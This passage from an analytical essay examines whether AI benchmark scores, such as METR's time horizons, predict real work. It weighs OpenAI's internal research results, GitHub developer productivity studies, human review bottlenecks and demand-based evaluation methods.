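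GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate could also be distorted if METR gave the harder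 tasks to better engineers, which the reanalysis could not test.

Equal increases in the horizon also don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

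Models tended to solve a given task either every time or never, so a 50% horizon does not mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. If attempts were independent, the fitted curves would imply that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. A task's length is only a rough guide to whether a model will solve it.

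### Does human time predict success on other work?

How long a task takes humans predicts models' success well across METR's software tasks as a whole, but less well elsewhere. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR found only a low correlation between the two on tasks that involved understanding videos. They report a similar result from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens and colleagues, 2026), in which workers judged how well models did text-based tasks from the labour market. Most success rates in that study were between 44% and 67%.

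When success depends only weakly on task length, a modest gain in what a model can do can greatly increase its horizon, which makes the horizon almost meaningless. Suppose a model's success rate on tasks at its current horizon rises from 50% to 62%. In METR's formula, that adds about 0.5 to α. The effect on the horizon depends on β, which reflects how strongly success depends on length. If β is 1, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.4, but if β is 0.1, it grows by a factor of 32.

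Even within software, measuring the best models has become harder. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR said this was because METR's test set had few very long tasks, the times people would need for those tasks were more often guesses, and the best models were close to solving the whole set. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Adding new tasks is expensive because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

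Changing the tasks also makes forecasts hard to judge. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called such forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). November's result of 27 hours came from a harder set of tasks, so although it is close to the January prediction, it doesn't show whether Cotra was right in January or in March.

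### Tasks without a checkable answer

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a program can score. Developers can train models on such tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks they can score automatically, so benchmarks often test the tasks on which training works best, and scores may overstate how well models do on other tasks.

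Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found evidence of faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR has begun to test this. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

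In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the relation between benchmark scores and open-ended performance is changing, so a formula that accurately predicted how well last year's models did open-ended work would overestimate this year's models.

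### Scores compared with real work

AI companies' figures on their own work allow a more direct comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. According to an account of that report, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

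A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's top figure. The models and tasks differ, so the ratio is very rough, but a gap this large suggests that a horizon measured on tidy, automatically marked tasks is a poor guide to the length of the real research tasks a model can handle.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds even larger gaps at 80% success, with benchmark-based horizons 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. These ratios are less reliable because Naam did not have METR horizons for the models and estimated them from another index of benchmark scores. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which would shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of tasks are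 impossible, a model has to solve 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only 59% of them to reach 50%.

Hong tested six models on real work at Epoch AI, and all of them fell short of the employee standard. Two of the six, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, so a top score on the index doesn't guarantee work of that standard. The index might still rank models correctly, but six models are too few to tell with much confidence.

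The Remote Labor Index tests AI on whole projects that people do remotely for pay, so it comes closer to the paid work in OpenAI's definition of AGI. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, which discusses the index, industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) writes that AI can now complete entire remote-work projects unassisted. A system could complete some projects and still fail at most, so employers need to know what share of its work a paying client would accept. Researchers could then compare that share with scores on ordinary benchmarks across many models. If the two were only weakly correlated, those benchmarks would be hard to defend as measures of progress toward AGI in OpenAI's sense.

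### From more code to more software

The largest studies of AI's effects outside the test concern programmers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the website GitHub and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

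| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions made available to users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces studied, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to find them.

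*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The company met that target in the tenth month. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain grew to about 50% as they used it more. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment.

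Neither study compared benchmark scores with outcomes model by model, but both contain some evidence. He and colleagues found no clear increase in gains after the release of three Anthropic models, two of which had done unusually well on programming benchmarks. They could easily have missed an increase, because their records don't show which model each developer was using. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects from later generations of tools, and the effects followed the timing of major model launches. This fits the view that better models get more done, although later tools also worked more independently.

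### A poor benchmark or a slow organisation?

A small rise in releases doesn't prove that programming benchmarks are poor predictors. Suppose model A produces twice as many good changes as model B, but a company can review only as many as B produces. The company would make the same number of releases with either model, even if a benchmark correctly ranked A higher.

Demirer and colleagues think human bottlenecks of this kind explain most of their pattern. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with equal weights,

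output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the AI's contribution and H is the human effort. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by only 21%, and no increase in A, however large, can raise it by more than 26%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan likewise expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. OpenAI warns in its September report that research has many bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably be slower than the report's figures for coding activity suggest.

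Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring the AI's work before it reaches the bottleneck. They could randomly assign models to similar teams and have the same reviewers judge the changes without knowing which model wrote them. If a higher-scoring model's changes passed review more often but releases stayed flat, the benchmark would have predicted correctly and the organisation would be limiting releases. Hiring more reviewers should then increase releases. If the changes passed no more often, the benchmark would have failed to predict performance, at least for that kind of work.

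OpenAI's internal results count only tasks that agents finished without human help, so a shortage of reviewers can't easily explain why the completion rate was only 46%. The gap between those results and METR's horizons is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the benchmark than the gap between commits and releases is.

Still, a human bottleneck depends partly on what AI can do. People review a model's code partly because it contains mistakes, and a model that made fewer would need less review. A system that could do most economically valuable work could presumably review code too. A persistent human bottleneck is therefore some evidence against a claim of AGI in OpenAI's sense, unless only law or habit keeps people in the job.

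### Predicting success from what a task requires

A single score can't predict uneven performance, such as OpenAI's 79% on one type of work and 25% on another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) uses a more detailed method, often called demand-based evaluation.

1. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands an item can make, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and several kinds of knowledge.
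2. A language model rates every item on each scale. In the version that *Scales++* (2025) describes, GPT-4o gives ratings from 0 to 5.
3. The researchers look at how a model's success changes as each demand rises. This gives the model a profile of ability levels on the same scales as the demands.
4. They train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from an item's ratings whether the model will get it right. One extra rating covers how hard the answer is to guess.

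Suppose a model can handle quantitative reasoning up to about level 4 but knowledge of law only up to level 2. A new question about inheritance tax requires level 2 quantitative reasoning and level 4 knowledge of law. The model's average score on a mixed benchmark might suggest that it will succeed, but its profile suggests that it will fail because it doesn't know enough law.

These levels don't depend on which people or models took the test, unlike the difficulties in item response theory. As models improve, testers can also add more demanding items without changing the scale.

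Zhou and colleagues report that the assessor predicts results on individual items well, both for familiar tasks and for tasks and whole benchmarks it had not seen. The results on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks matter most, because a method that works only on more items of the same kind supports only generalisation in Kane's sense. The assessor's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, since a program that always predicted success would be right 90% of the time for a model that solves 90% of the items.

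The scales reflect a view of which abilities matter, but researchers can test that view by using the scales to make predictions. If removing the ratings for spatial reasoning made no difference to predictions on new tasks, that scale wouldn't be needed for prediction. If predictions failed for a whole class of tasks, the list might be missing an ability. The method's main limitation is that it still predicts only answers to test items. A week-long project would be much harder to rate because its demands change along the way and depend on what the model did earlier.

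### Are outcomes just another assumption?

Critics can object that outcomes like these are no more neutral than the tests. Judging a benchmark by how well it predicts software releases assumes that intelligence leads to releases, which suits OpenAI's definition of AGI better than Chollet's. A small system that learns efficiently but can't do a whole job might earn nothing, so a benchmark that correctly gave it a high score would look like a failure. The outcome used to check a test therefore needs validating too, which psychologists call the criterion problem.

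Outcome measures can fail in the same ways as tests. Once the company that He and colleagues studied made pull requests its target, developers had a reason to submit more of them, regardless of their value. He and colleagues checked for the most obvious trick, splitting work into smaller pieces, and found that the added pull requests were larger than before. They still describe the number of pull requests as only a proxy for productivity.

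The objection is correct that a score that predicts freelance earnings is a good measure of how much a system can earn, and that calling this intelligence takes a further argument. But many people don't need that argument. A government planning for unemployment wants to know which jobs AI will be able to do, whether or not that ability counts as intelligence.

Prediction also avoids the circular reasoning that misled people about chess. Researchers can't control how the outcome they choose turns out, so a score can fail to predict it. They are less likely to rely on a bad outcome if they predict several that have little in common. For example, Chollet's theory implies that a good measure of learning efficiency should predict how quickly a model picks up an unfamiliar office procedure and how well it learns to use a new scientific instrument, even among models of the same size and age. ARC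 Prize claims that its first test foreshadowed the usefulness of reasoning models, which is a single prediction of this kind about one change in the technology. A series of correct predictions, published before the results, would be much harder to attribute to luck or to a convenient choice of outcome.
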